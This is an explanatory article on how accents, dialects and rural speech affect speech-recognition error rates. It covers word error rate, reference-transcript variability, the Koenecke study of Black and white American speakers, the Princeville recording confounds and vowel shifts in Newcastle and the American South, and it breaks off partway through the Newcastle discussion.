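# Dialect, accent and rural speech as sources of error in speech recognition

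## Accent, dialect and how recognition errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer program called a speech recogniser. When a young British man said "You support Leicester", the recogniser CrisperWhisper transcribed it as "You sport less time". Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, found this mistake in conversations among thirteen men aged 19 to 29 from Leicester and Bradford. Errors made up about a tenth of the transcripts, even though the men were recorded in a quiet room, with a microphone at each speaker's neck and one voice at a time.

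In 2005 the best speech recognisers made 20 to 30 errors for every hundred words. The leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now average about 4.4, and about 2 when people read aloud. These averages include both speakers whose words are transcribed almost perfectly and speakers whose words are often transcribed wrongly. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that regional and ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for a system trained only on standard speech. Place and income are relevant because they shape how people talk. Whether a resulting gap in accuracy counts as bias depends on what causes it and how researchers measured it.

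### Accents, dialects and the standard variety

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The standard variety is the one that schools, broadcasters and publishers favour. It has that status because of who uses it, and linguists regard it as no more complex or regular than other varieties. Markl and Lai (2023), in *Everyone has an accent*, point out that on these definitions the standard variety is itself a dialect. Received Pronunciation, which British private schools have passed on among the upper class, is an accent just as Liverpool's Scouse is. A person can also speak the standard dialect in a regional accent, as someone from Newcastle usually does when reading a news report aloud.

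A dialect feature is a single point of pronunciation, grammar or vocabulary on which a variety differs from the standard. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Princeville, a rural town in eastern North Carolina: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The speaker uses African American English (AAE), a rule-governed family of varieties that many Black Americans speak. A linguist marked five features in the sentence. Three are in pronunciation (the missing final consonant of "at", the hard opening consonant of "that" and the vowel-like "r" in "Enterprise") and two are in grammar ("name" has no plural "-s", and "done" marks the change as complete). The sentence's dialect density is the number of features divided by the number of words, here 5 divided by 13.

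People often say that somebody "has an accent", implying that others have none, and the same habit appears throughout the research literature. For *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) searched seven leading journals and conferences for papers from 2022 that mentioned speech recognition together with accent or dialect, and found 22 that discussed the subject. Two people coded each paper. None of the 22 defined accent or dialect. In six, the researchers treated some speakers as having no accent, for instance by using a rating scale whose lowest step was "no accent/negligible accent". In 20, they assumed some accent as the default, but they named it in only three of those.

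Leaving the default accent unnamed is a practical problem as well as a discourtesy. If a paper reports that a recogniser fails on "accented English", readers in Glasgow and Atlanta will assume different baselines, and neither can repeat the test. An unnamed default can also become part of the field's tools. LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, was divided by running an existing recogniser over all its speakers and splitting them roughly in half by error rate, with the low-error half labelled "clean" and the rest "other". The "clean" half has better sound quality and accents closer to US English.

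Prinos and colleagues also consider the people who write the transcripts used to train and score recognisers. People best understand the accents they are used to hearing, so a transcriber who does not know an accent will mishear more of it, and those mistakes then enter both the training and the scoring. Thirteen of the 22 papers never mentioned anyone listening to the speech, and only one described the accent background of anybody who had labelled it. Prinos and colleagues therefore doubt that extra recordings alone would close the gaps. However, they counted only what the papers reported and did not measure how often transcribers mishear, so the size of this effect remains unknown.

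Their sample is small and covers a single year. Markl and Lai looked at a longer period, Interspeech conference papers from 2004 to 2022, and found much the same thing. Their search for "accented" turned up 66 papers about accent variation, of which 12 named the accent in the title. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, say that the misconception persists, but they cite Prinos and colleagues for this and made no new count. The proposed remedies are for researchers to name every accent they work on, including the majority's, and to choose transcribers who are fluent listeners of that accent.

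### From sound to words

A recogniser typically starts by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds, and measuring how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. A word in English conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or some 25 slices. The program then weighs the fit between the slices and a candidate string of words against the likelihood of that string as a piece of language. In simplified form, it looks for the words with the highest value of

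log P(words | sound) + λ · log P(words)

where P(words | sound) is the probability of the words given the recording, P(words) is their probability as text, and λ is a weight that the developers tune.

Errors can come from either the part of the system that matches sounds or the part that judges which word sequences are likely. "You sport less time" is an odd sentence, but it fits the sound of "support" and "Leicester" fairly well. "Support", said quickly, is close to "sport", and "Leicester" is pronounced "Lester", so it begins with the same sounds (l, e, s, t) as "less time". The opposite case also occurs in the recordings of Harrington and colleagues, where one man said "for long time" and the transcript has "for a long time". No sound corresponds to that "a", but the phrase is much more common with it.

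Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a string of words. It is roughly the number of reasonable continuations at each step, so a low figure means predictable wording. Using the text model GPT-2, Koenecke and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 67 for "he's a pastor" and 305 for "he a pastor", which is regular AAE grammar.

Engineers have combined the two kinds of evidence in different ways, and three designs matter for the studies of dialect.

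The oldest design is a pipeline of separate parts. An acoustic model links the recording to speech sounds, a pronunciation model links speech sounds to spellings, and a language model, which developers can train on text alone, estimates which word sequences are likely. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can ask which one causes an error. Koenecke and colleagues framed their study of commercial systems this way.

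The second design is the self-supervised encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0. Its developers first train a network on recordings without transcripts, by hiding stretches of the audio and having the network predict what is missing. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of transcribed recordings. After that it outputs one character, or a blank, for every 20 milliseconds or so of sound. A fixed rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. The output for "dinner" therefore needs a blank between the two n's, or the rule will produce "diner". This method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), treats each character as independent of its neighbours, given the sound. It therefore doesn't learn a language model, and Jurafsky and Martin say that adding one is essential. Without one, it can produce strings that are not words.

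OpenAI's Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into numerical vectors, and the decoder produces text from them one word or word fragment at a time. Each choice depends on both the audio and the text so far, so the decoder is a language model with audio as an extra input. It learned which word sequences are likely from the transcripts that accompanied about 680,000 hours of training recordings. CrisperWhisper is a variant of Whisper.

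Merging the acoustic and language models makes errors harder to explain, because neither model can be tested separately. It also tends to produce errors that read well. Of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues examined, 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense in context and resembled what the speaker had said. Such errors would be hard to spot when checking the transcript.

### Word error rate

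To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript, which a human has written or corrected. The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference transcript.

A program first lines up the two texts so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other. Jurafsky and Martin show an example from CALLHOME, a collection of telephone calls, mostly between relatives and close friends. The reference has thirteen words.

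| Reference | Recogniser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i | i | correct |
| – | got | inserted |
| – | it | inserted |
| um | to | substituted |
| the | the | correct |
| phone | – | deleted |
| is | fullest | substituted |
| i | i | correct |
| left | love | substituted |
| the | to | substituted |
| portable | portable | correct |
| – | form | inserted |
| phone | of | substituted |
| upstairs | stores | substituted |
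| last | last | correct |
| night | night | correct |

There are six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, so WER = (6 + 1 + 3) / 13 = 76.9%.

The labels on individual words are partly arbitrary. A human reader would match "form" with "phone" and "of stores" with "upstairs", but the program pairs "phone" with "of" and treats "form" as an insertion. The total is the same either way, but the pairing matters for tracing errors to particular words or sounds. For this reason, Harrington and colleagues let one error span several words. When a man said "summer's" and the transcript had "some of us", they counted one error where the usual method counts three, so their figure of about a tenth is not strictly a WER.

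"You sport less time" has a WER of 100%, even though "you" is right, because it contains two substitutions and one insertion against three reference words. WER can exceed 100% when there are more errors than reference words. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports 102.15% over thirty speakers. WER is commonly described as the percentage of words a system gets wrong, which does no harm at low values.

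A more serious weakness is that every error counts equally, whatever its effect on meaning. If the recogniser drops "at" from "I was at home", the meaning survives. If it adds "not", it reverses the meaning, which could be disastrous in a police interview. Both transcripts have an error rate of 25%. Researchers have built alternatives that score how close two texts are in meaning, but the scores are hard to interpret, and Jurafsky and Martin report that no replacement has won agreement across applications.

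### The reference transcript

WER counts every difference from the reference transcript as an error, but transcribers differ among themselves. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, collected four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews from several US places. The linguists who built the corpus produced one transcript, and commercial services produced the other three. The human transcripts differed from each other by 10 to 20% WER, and two recognisers' scores changed by about five points depending on which transcript was the reference. Choices about fillers, repetitions and false starts explained the largest share of the differences, followed by dialect grammar that some transcribers had apparently rewritten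 as standard grammar.

A difference of five points is large in this field. If teams with different transcription habits had each transcribed one of two groups of speakers, a gap of that size could appear between the groups even if the system recognized both equally well.

The problem is not limited to AAE. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared word-for-word transcripts with tidied ones that kept every content word. The two differed by 3.7% WER on recorded talks and 12.1% on meetings.

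Some reference transcripts are also biased towards the recogniser. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and despite their phonetic training they missed several errors in the first rounds. Reading a wrong word while listening makes it easier to mishear the speech as that word. The researchers also left out 69 stretches of speech that they could not make out. CrisperWhisper had produced text for 57 of these, and that text was not scored as right or wrong.

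Before scoring, researchers clean both texts so that trivial differences do not count as errors. They remove capitals and punctuation, treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and convert British spellings to American. Koenecke and colleagues, who drew their Black and white speakers from two different collections, also changed "aks" to "ask", because none of the five systems they tested writes "aks". They changed "gonna" to "going to" and deleted fillers and swear words. These rules are sensible, but each one excludes certain differences from the error count, so a study with other rules will get different numbers.

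Cleaning can also introduce errors. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, tested the cleaning code that OpenAI published with Whisper on pairs of equivalent texts. When the reference was "One hundred, two, one, one" and the output was "100, 2, 1, 1", the code merged the reference into the single number 10211 but left the output as four words, which gave a correct transcript a WER of 400%. On Polish parliamentary speeches, a correct transcript with digits and one with number words differed by more than 2% WER.

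An effect of that size can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on a second set of Polish speeches, once normally and once with a prompt that made it write numbers as words. When the reference also had numbers as words, the prompted version had the lower error rate, 7.52% against 7.85%. After they put all numbers into the same form, it had the higher one, 7.23% against 6.97%. In the Garrusi Kurdish study, the scoring software wrongly split 170 reference words in two, which raised the reference word count from 9,763 to 9,933.

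One option is to allow several correct answers in the reference transcript. With *asr_eval* (2026), a set of scoring tools, a transcriber can list "Fourth" and "4th" as equally good, or "fantasy" and "fantasies" where the ending is hard to hear, and the program accepts either. Thinking of the alternatives is more work for the transcriber.

### Averaging over utterances or over speakers

The WER for a group of speakers depends on how the researcher averages it. Suppose a group has two members. One contributes 90 recordings with a WER of 10% each, and the other contributes 10 recordings with a WER of 40% each. Averaging over recordings gives (90 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 13%. Averaging within each speaker first, then across speakers, gives (10 + 40) / 2 = 25%. Dividing total errors by total words may give a third figure, because longer recordings then count for more.

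Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue for averaging error rates by speaker. Otherwise the most talkative people have the most influence on the group's average, and a statistical test will treat a hundred recordings of one person as a hundred people. The drawback is that the number of speakers becomes the sample size. Assuming what they consider typical variation between speakers, they calculate that a study needs about 35 people in each group to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Recording each person for longer helps only a little.

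Even a properly calculated average can hide wide variation. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dutch recognisers on read speech from five groups. One system had an average error rate of 37.2%, but its rate was 18.4% for native teenagers and 57.5% for adults who had learned Dutch as a second language. In every group, some utterances were transcribed perfectly and others very badly, and the median error rate was usually lower than the mean. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and standard deviation alongside the mean.

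## Error rates in five American places, two of them rural

Average error rates can also hide differences between places. The best-known figures on this come from the comparison of Black and white Americans by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews from five places, two of them rural. They ran the tests in spring 2019, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, so the error rates are out of date. But later researchers have repeatedly reused some of the recordings, and the ranking of the five places is still hard to explain.

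### The gap between Black and white speakers

The Black speakers come from three CORAAL sites: Princeville, which is small, rural and almost entirely Black; Rochester, a mid-sized city in western New York; and Washington, DC. The white speakers come from Voices of California, a collection of interviews from across the state. Koenecke and colleagues used those from Sacramento, the state capital, and Humboldt County, a rural and mostly white area in the north.

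The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. Age and gender also affect error rates, so they matched the snippets on both. They used a statistical model to estimate, from the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, then paired snippets from Black and white speakers with nearly equal estimates. That left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in total.

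The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's the most (45% and 23%). Apple's system may have done worse because it transcribed the audio as it came in, whereas the others seem to have processed the whole snippet first. Black men had the highest average, 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, white men at 21% and white women at 17%.

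The difference is larger among the worst transcripts. The recognisers produced transcripts with a WER above 50%, which could be considered useless, for 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. These figures are for transcription services and may not apply to voice assistants, because the companies did not disclose whether Siri or Alexa ran on the same software.

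### Two rural places at opposite ends

For each snippet, Koenecke and colleagues averaged the WER over the five systems and then took the median for each place. They also measured dialect density at the three CORAAL sites.

| Place | Setting | Speakers | Year and equipment | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | rural | 21 | 2004, cassette | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | city | 39 | 2016, digital | 31% | 0.088 |
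| Rochester | city | 13 | 2016, digital | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | city | 17 | 2014, digital | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County | rural | 25 | 2017, digital | 15% | – |

The two rural places have the highest and the lowest error rates. Rural Humboldt's rate is three points lower than Sacramento's, so living in the country does not raise error rates everywhere. Race does not fully explain the differences either, since the error rate for Black speakers in Rochester is much closer to the rate for white speakers in Sacramento than to the rate for Black speakers in Washington.

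Koenecke and colleagues explain the ranking of the three CORAAL sites by dialect density. A linguist who knew AAE listened to 50 snippets from each site and noted every AAE feature in their pronunciation or grammar. About seven in eight of these features were in pronunciation. The Princeville sentence about Carolina Enterprise has a density of 0.38, twice the town's average. Rochester's average is a quarter of Princeville's. Two other sociolinguists each coded ten of the snippets, and their scores correlated with the first coder's at 0.92 and 0.74, so the measure doesn't depend much on who does the coding.

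Snippets with higher dialect density also had higher error rates. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.74. Density is also consistent with the gap in error rates between the sexes, since the Black men in the sample averaged 0.13 and the Black women 0.096.

This is good evidence that heavier use of AAE goes with more errors, but it has two limits. The coder counted only AAE features, so the California sites have no density measure, and the coder did not count any local features in Humboldt speech. The correlation also pools all three towns, so anything else that sets Princeville apart from Washington and Rochester will strengthen it, even if it has nothing to do with dialect. Koenecke and colleagues said that with so few speakers they could not tell whether the pattern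 holds for these places in general or only for the people in the sample.

### Sound or wording

Dialect words missing from the systems' vocabularies could not account for the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues approximated each system's vocabulary by collecting every word it had produced in any transcript. These lists contained between 98 and 99% of the words said by speakers in both groups.

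They then measured how predictable the speakers' word sequences were, using perplexity scores from three public text models because the companies' language models were not public. The Black speakers' wording was easier to predict with all three. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. This is surprising because the same model did badly on "he a pastor". The researchers attributed the result partly to the Black speakers' smaller vocabulary, 5,651 different words against 6,280, which makes each word easier to predict. They concluded that the language models did not cause the gap in error rates and that, on wording alone, the Black speakers should have been easier to transcribe.

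That conclusion is too broad, because average perplexity can be low even when it is high in the minority of sentences with AAE grammar, and errors may well be concentrated in those sentences. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports higher error rates in utterances that leave out "is" or "are".

For the last test, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. Microsoft's WER on these phrases was 13% for the Black speakers and 7% for the white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. The averages across the five systems were about 19% and 10%. Because the words were the same, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, which they believed had trouble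 with the pronunciation, rhythm and intonation of AAE. They thought the likely cause was a shortage of Black speech in the training recordings.

The comparison rules out wording as the cause of the gap on those phrases. The ratio between the groups' error rates is much the same as in the full sample, but the gap is 10 points instead of 16, so other causes may contribute in longer stretches of speech. More importantly, "acoustic" covers everything in the recording. The two groups came from different collections, with different rooms, interviewers and equipment, and a poor microphone raises the error rate on identical words just as an unfamiliar accent does.

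The groups also differed in where they lived, with all the Black speakers in the East and all the white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates despite their differences, but they asked for a comparison within one region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports a gap between Black and white speakers within the Pacific Northwest, but its main analysis uses only about four hours of speech and leaves out conversation, where dialect features are more frequent.

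### The Princeville cassettes

The recording format shown in the table above, rather than dialect, might explain Princeville's error rate. The interviewers there used cassette tape, which was later digitised, while those at the other four places used digital recorders. Koenecke and colleagues disclosed this and thought it unlikely to affect their main results. They have a good case on the racial gap, because the Washington interviews were recorded digitally and the median error rate there was still 31%. Tape is more likely to have affected the ranking of the places, because the only rural Black site is also the only one recorded on tape.

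Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested Whisper large-v2 on a later release of CORAAL that had more sites. They first gave Whisper the full interviews, including the interviewers' speech. Princeville had the highest WER, 33.2%, followed by the Lower East Side of Manhattan with 26.6% and an older set of Washington interviews, from 1968 and 1969, with 22.1%. Rochester had the lowest, 13.7%. The paper's first list attaches some of these figures to the wrong sites, but the discussion after it corrects them. The three sites with the highest WER all had weaknesses in their recordings. Princeville was recorded on cassette and the older Washington set on reel-to-reel tape, and the Lower East Side interviewees had no microphone of their own.

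Princeville stood out much more when Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances. Its WER was 56%, compared with 25 to 27% for Atlanta and Valdosta, the two Georgia sites, which they considered close to North Carolina in geography and history.

They then looked for Princeville speech recorded on better equipment and found it in a documentary film, *This Side of the River*, in which Black residents talk about everyday matters much as speakers do in the CORAAL interviews. On 316 utterances from the film, Whisper's WER was 29.3%, about half the rate for the cassettes and only a little above the rates for Georgia. Taken at face value, this means that most of Princeville's excess error came from the cassette recordings.

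Recording quality may not be the only reason for the difference in errors between the film and the cassettes. The film has different speakers, who may use fewer dialect features. Film-makers also tend to keep speech that an audience can follow, and people may speak more carefully to a camera than to an interviewer at home. Li and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and list speaking style among the things still to examine. A firmer test would record the same speakers on both kinds of equipment, or add tape noise to clean recordings and measure the rise in errors.

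Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on half of the CORAAL utterances, which lowered its average WER across the sites from 34.4% to 27.2%. On the film, the fine-tuned model's WER was 82.1%, higher than on any CORAAL site, including the cassettes, although they had expected it to improve there too. They had kept the encoder fixed and changed only the decoder, so the model processed sound as before. Presumably the decoder had adapted to something particular to CORAAL. One version of Whisper had a much lower error rate on the film's 316 utterances than on the cassettes, and the other had a much higher one, which is a reason for caution about any single figure from the film.

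On full interviews from Washington, Whisper's WER was 22.1% for the reel-to-reel tapes of the 1960s and 19.8% for the digital recordings made nearly fifty years later. This difference of about two points suggests that tape itself need not raise error rates much, although a cassette recorder in 2004 may have been worse than good reel-to-reel equipment, and the city's speech could have changed over two generations. Princeville's WER exceeded that of the Georgia sites by 12 to 14 points when the researchers fed in full interviews, and by about 30 points when they fed in single utterances. More context may help Whisper compensate for poor sound, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

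*Race and Regionality on the ASpIRE ASR Model* (Le, 2021) tested ASpIRE, an older open system trained on telephone conversations, on recordings from four CORAAL sites. Because the model takes telephone-quality sound as input, Le reduced all the recordings to the same low sampling rate. This removed any difference between the sites in the higher frequencies, but not differences in hiss, distortion or microphone position. Princeville still had the highest WER, 50.5%, compared with 28.0% for Rochester.

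Le also separately scored 333 common one-syllable words, some of which contain consonants that often differ in AAE or vowels that vary by region.

| One-syllable words | Rochester | Princeville | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 333 | 24.4% | 48.1% | 23.8 points |
| With consonants that often differ in AAE | 25.7% | 51.6% | 25.9 points |
| With vowels that vary by region | 21.0% | 45.1% | 24.1 points |

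Le attributes the high error rate in Princeville to speech that is both strongly Southern and Black, which the training data hardly covered. But the difference in error rate between the towns is almost the same for every kind of word. Either poor audio or a strong accent that affects nearly every word would produce this pattern, so the figures fit both explanations.

The cassette recordings may also have affected the dialect densities. The linguist who coded the Princeville snippets worked from them, and a final "t" lost in the recording would sound much like one the speaker dropped. Nobody has measured whether this happened often enough to matter.

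### Princeville's wording

Li and colleagues tested whether Princeville differed from the other sites in its transcripts as well as its recordings. They trained a small language model on each site's transcripts and measured how well it predicted the transcripts from the other sites. The models worked character by character, so perplexity here is measured per character rather than per word.

Princeville was the hardest site to predict for all six models trained elsewhere. Their perplexities on it ranged from 9.0 to 13.8, compared with 7.0 to 7.9 on Rochester. These models process only text, so tape noise could affect the result only where it made the transcribers mishear. Valdosta, the other site that Li and colleagues class as rural, was the second hardest for most of the models. The models trained on Princeville and Valdosta were each the best at predicting the other site. This suggests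 that the two sites may have something in common, but the evidence is weak because both models also did well on most other sites. Perplexity doesn't identify the features responsible, and topics or place names could account for some of the difference.

Princeville therefore differs from the other sites in both its language and its recordings. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance", meaning that where a recording comes from determines both how people talk and how well the equipment picked them up. Separating the effects of language and recording quality on the error rate would require some good recordings of Princeville's language and some bad recordings of Rochester's. The film is an attempt to supply the good recordings from Princeville.

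### Later systems on the same recordings

Researchers have tested several later or different systems on the same CORAAL sites, and the order of the towns has not changed.

| System | Rochester | Washington (2010s) | Princeville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, median | 20% | 31% | 38% |
| ASpIRE | 28.0% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| Whisper large-v2, full interviews | 13.7% | 19.8% | 33.2% |
| Four self-supervised encoders, combined | 40.1% | in between | 46.3% |

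Only the ranking of the places can be compared across rows, because the researchers cut, cleaned and averaged their data differently, and the ASpIRE and Whisper figures include the interviewers' speech. Whisper was much more accurate than ASpIRE at every site, but its WER for Princeville was 2.4 times its WER for Rochester, a larger ratio than the commercial systems had in 2019.

The self-supervised encoders are the exception. Chang and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 and three similar models on the snippets from the 2020 study, and the two towns were only six points apart. The gap was small because the systems, which had learned to transcribe from 100 hours of audiobooks, did badly with conversation everywhere. On the 150 snippets with a dialect density, density and WER correlated at between 0.44 and 0.61, depending on the model, which was a weaker link than in 2020.

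For comparison, Chang and colleagues used young white speakers from six dialect regions, all recorded in a soundproofed booth. The WER for these speakers ranged from 27.5% for the Midland to 34.5% for the Mid-Atlantic. Region alone produced a difference as large as the one between Princeville and Rochester in the same test. The booth recordings scored higher than CORAAL on an automatic measure of sound quality, 3.0 against 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the overall gap between the two collections.

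Other tests do not report error rates by site. According to Chang and colleagues, Google's Universal Speech Model, trained on 12 million hours of audio, had a WER of 11.2% across the whole CORAAL collection. Mojarad and Tang ran five open systems on speech from all eight CORAAL sites and pooled the results. They acknowledge that differences between sites and recording conditions may explain part of the effect they found for missing "is" and "are". The largest recent comparison over time, *Connecting the Dots* by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), covers 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 but uses other recordings. None of these researchers retested the interviews from Sacramento and Humboldt, so the low error rate for rural white speakers comes only from the 2019 tests.

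### What the five places can show about rural speech

The samples are small, and only Washington's reaches the 35 or so speakers that Herron and colleagues consider necessary to detect a ten-point gap. The 18-point gap between Princeville and Rochester is large enough to take seriously even with 21 and 13 speakers, but the three-point gap between Sacramento and Humboldt is not, and another 25 people from Humboldt could easily reverse it.

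The larger problem is that there is only one rural site for each race, and adding speakers from the same places would not solve it. Princeville and Humboldt differ in race, region, decade of interview and recording equipment, any of which could affect the error rate. Humboldt's low error rates show that living in the country is not enough to cause high ones. Princeville's position is consistent across very different systems, so it is not peculiar to the software of 2019. But those tests all used the same cassettes, so they cannot show whether the tape affected the error rate.

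The closest thing to a fair comparison of town and country in these studies is between Valdosta and Atlanta, both in Georgia. The speakers at both sites are Black, and the interviewers at both used digital recorders between 2017 and 2019. On full interviews, Whisper's WER was 19.1% for Valdosta and 21.1% for Atlanta, so it did slightly better on the supposedly rural site. Even this is weak evidence, because there were 12 speakers from Valdosta and 13 from Atlanta, and many of the Atlanta speakers had grown up elsewhere. Valdosta is also a city itself, whereas Princeville has 2,154 inhabitants. A proper test would record people from Princeville and from a nearby city with the same microphones.

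## How pronunciation causes errors

The errors that Koenecke and colleagues found on identical phrases suggest that the cause is how the speech sounds, but an error rate does not show which sounds are responsible. To identify them, linguists have to compare each wrong word with the recording, and several teams have done so.

### From a shifted vowel to a wrong word

Speakers make different vowels by changing the shape of the mouth, which strengthens some bands of frequencies in the voice, called formants. The lowest formant, F1, rises as the mouth opens, and the next, F2, rises as the tongue moves forward, so a chart of F1 against F2 maps the vowels. Some vowels stay at one point on the chart and others move across it. In southern England, the vowel of "say" starts near the middle of the chart and glides up towards the vowel of "see".

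In training, a recogniser learns from many hours of speech which patterns of sound go with which spellings. It then gives a word a higher probability the more closely a speaker's vowel resembles the training examples of that word. Errors follow when a speaker's normal pronunciation of one vowel is closer to the training examples of another. This happens whether or not the system labels individual speech sounds as an intermediate step.

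Many people in Newcastle pronounce "say" with a long vowel that has little or no upward glide. This makes it closer to the standard vowel of "see", which is also long and fairly steady. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, found that the commercial recogniser Rev AI transcribed "say" as "see", or "saying" as "seeing", 36 times. It also transcribed "fail" as "feel" and "sale" as "seal".

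The example below uses invented figures to show when this produces an error. Suppose a recognizer has only two candidates, "say" and "see", and scores each by multiplying how well it fits the sound by how likely it is in the sentence.

| Speaker and sentence | Score of "say" | Score of "see" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, "you can say that" | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | say |
| Newcastle, "you can say that" | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | see |
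| Newcastle, "he didn't say a word" | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | say |

The vowel in a Newcastle pronunciation of "say" fits "see" better. In "he didn't say a word", the context outweighs the sound, and the recognizer transcribes "say" correctly. In "you can say that", both words are equally plausible, so the recognizer relies on the sound and writes "you can see that".

Recognisers do seem to rely on context in this way. *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023) tested systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from Washington State, who read a connected passage and single words in the frame "write ___ today". Error rates were generally higher on the single words, where the frame gives no clue to the word. Part of the difference may come from the words themselves, because linguists chose them to bring out particular contrasts in sound.

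Changing the training examples can also change the output for the same recording. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a recogniser that transcribed "car" as "cough" until it was trained further on AAE. On word sequences that occurred in both AAE and mainstream speech, the further training reduced its WER for AAE from 2.1% to 1.8% but raised it for mainstream speech from 1.2% to 1.3%.

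However, recognisers do not usually replace a word with a near neighbour. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that, without a language model, only 1,006 of 12,734 wrong transcriptions of the target words (7.9%) were neighbours in this sense. The share may be low partly because such a recogniser can produce non-words.

### The Southern Vowel Shift

In parts of the American South, several vowels have changed together in a pattern linguists call the Southern Vowel Shift. It starts with the vowel of "ride", which loses its glide, so the word sounds like "rahd". The vowels of "bait" and "bet" then move past each other, and in some places those of "beat" and "bit" do the same.

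| Word | Change in the vowel | Standard word it may resemble |
|---|---|---|
| ride | loses its glide | rod |
| bait | starts lower and further back | bite |
| bet | moves up and forward, often lengthens | bait |
| beat | starts lower | bait |
| bit | moves up and forward, often lengthens | beat |

Southern speakers can tell these words apart because the vowels have moved as a set. "Bait" can move towards the old position of "bite" because "bite" has left it. Confusion arises only when a listener or a recogniser expects the vowels to be in different positions. Because "say" moves towards "see" in Newcastle but towards "sigh" in the South, extra recordings from one place may not reduce errors for the other.

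Lai and colleagues tested the shift's effect on a recogniser in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), published in the journal *American Speech*. They recruited speakers from eastern Tennessee, in southern Appalachia, and a reference group from central Pennsylvania, which is Appalachian but not southern. Everyone read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a short standard text. The researchers then ran the recordings through DARLA (Dartmouth Linguistic Automation), a tool that linguists use to transcribe speech and measure its vowels.

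DARLA misidentified more vowels in the Tennessee recordings. Lai and colleagues compared each misidentified vowel with the one DARLA had put in its place and attributed 50.2% of the errors in the southern recordings to the shift.

Both groups read the same texts, so dialect grammar and vocabulary can hardly explain the difference, which makes this a cleaner test of pronunciation than most. But the analysis leaves out consonants, so the 50.2% is a share of vowel errors, not of all errors. Some vowels are easy to confuse in anyone's speech, so a few of the errors that match the shift would probably have occurred without it. The figure could be higher in conversation, because people tend to use fewer local features when they read aloud.

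The main limitation is the recogniser, DARLA, which uses an older pipeline design and makes many errors with everybody. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* reports its word error rate in the Appalachian region as 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English. Because the rate is so high even for the better-recognised group, the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would mistake a southern vowel. They are better evidence of which vowels are at risk.

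### Three thousand errors in Newcastle

Serditova and Tang used a much better recogniser and unscripted speech. Their recordings come from the Diachronic Electronic Corpus of Tyneside English, which has 72 hours of speech by 160 people from the Newcastle area. In earlier work with a colleague, they tried four systems on a sample and dropped Google's and Deepgram's because of their high error rates. Of the remaining two, Rev AI, set to British English, had an average WER of 31.95% and did better than CrisperWhisper. They chose the best system to show that even it makes many dialect errors.

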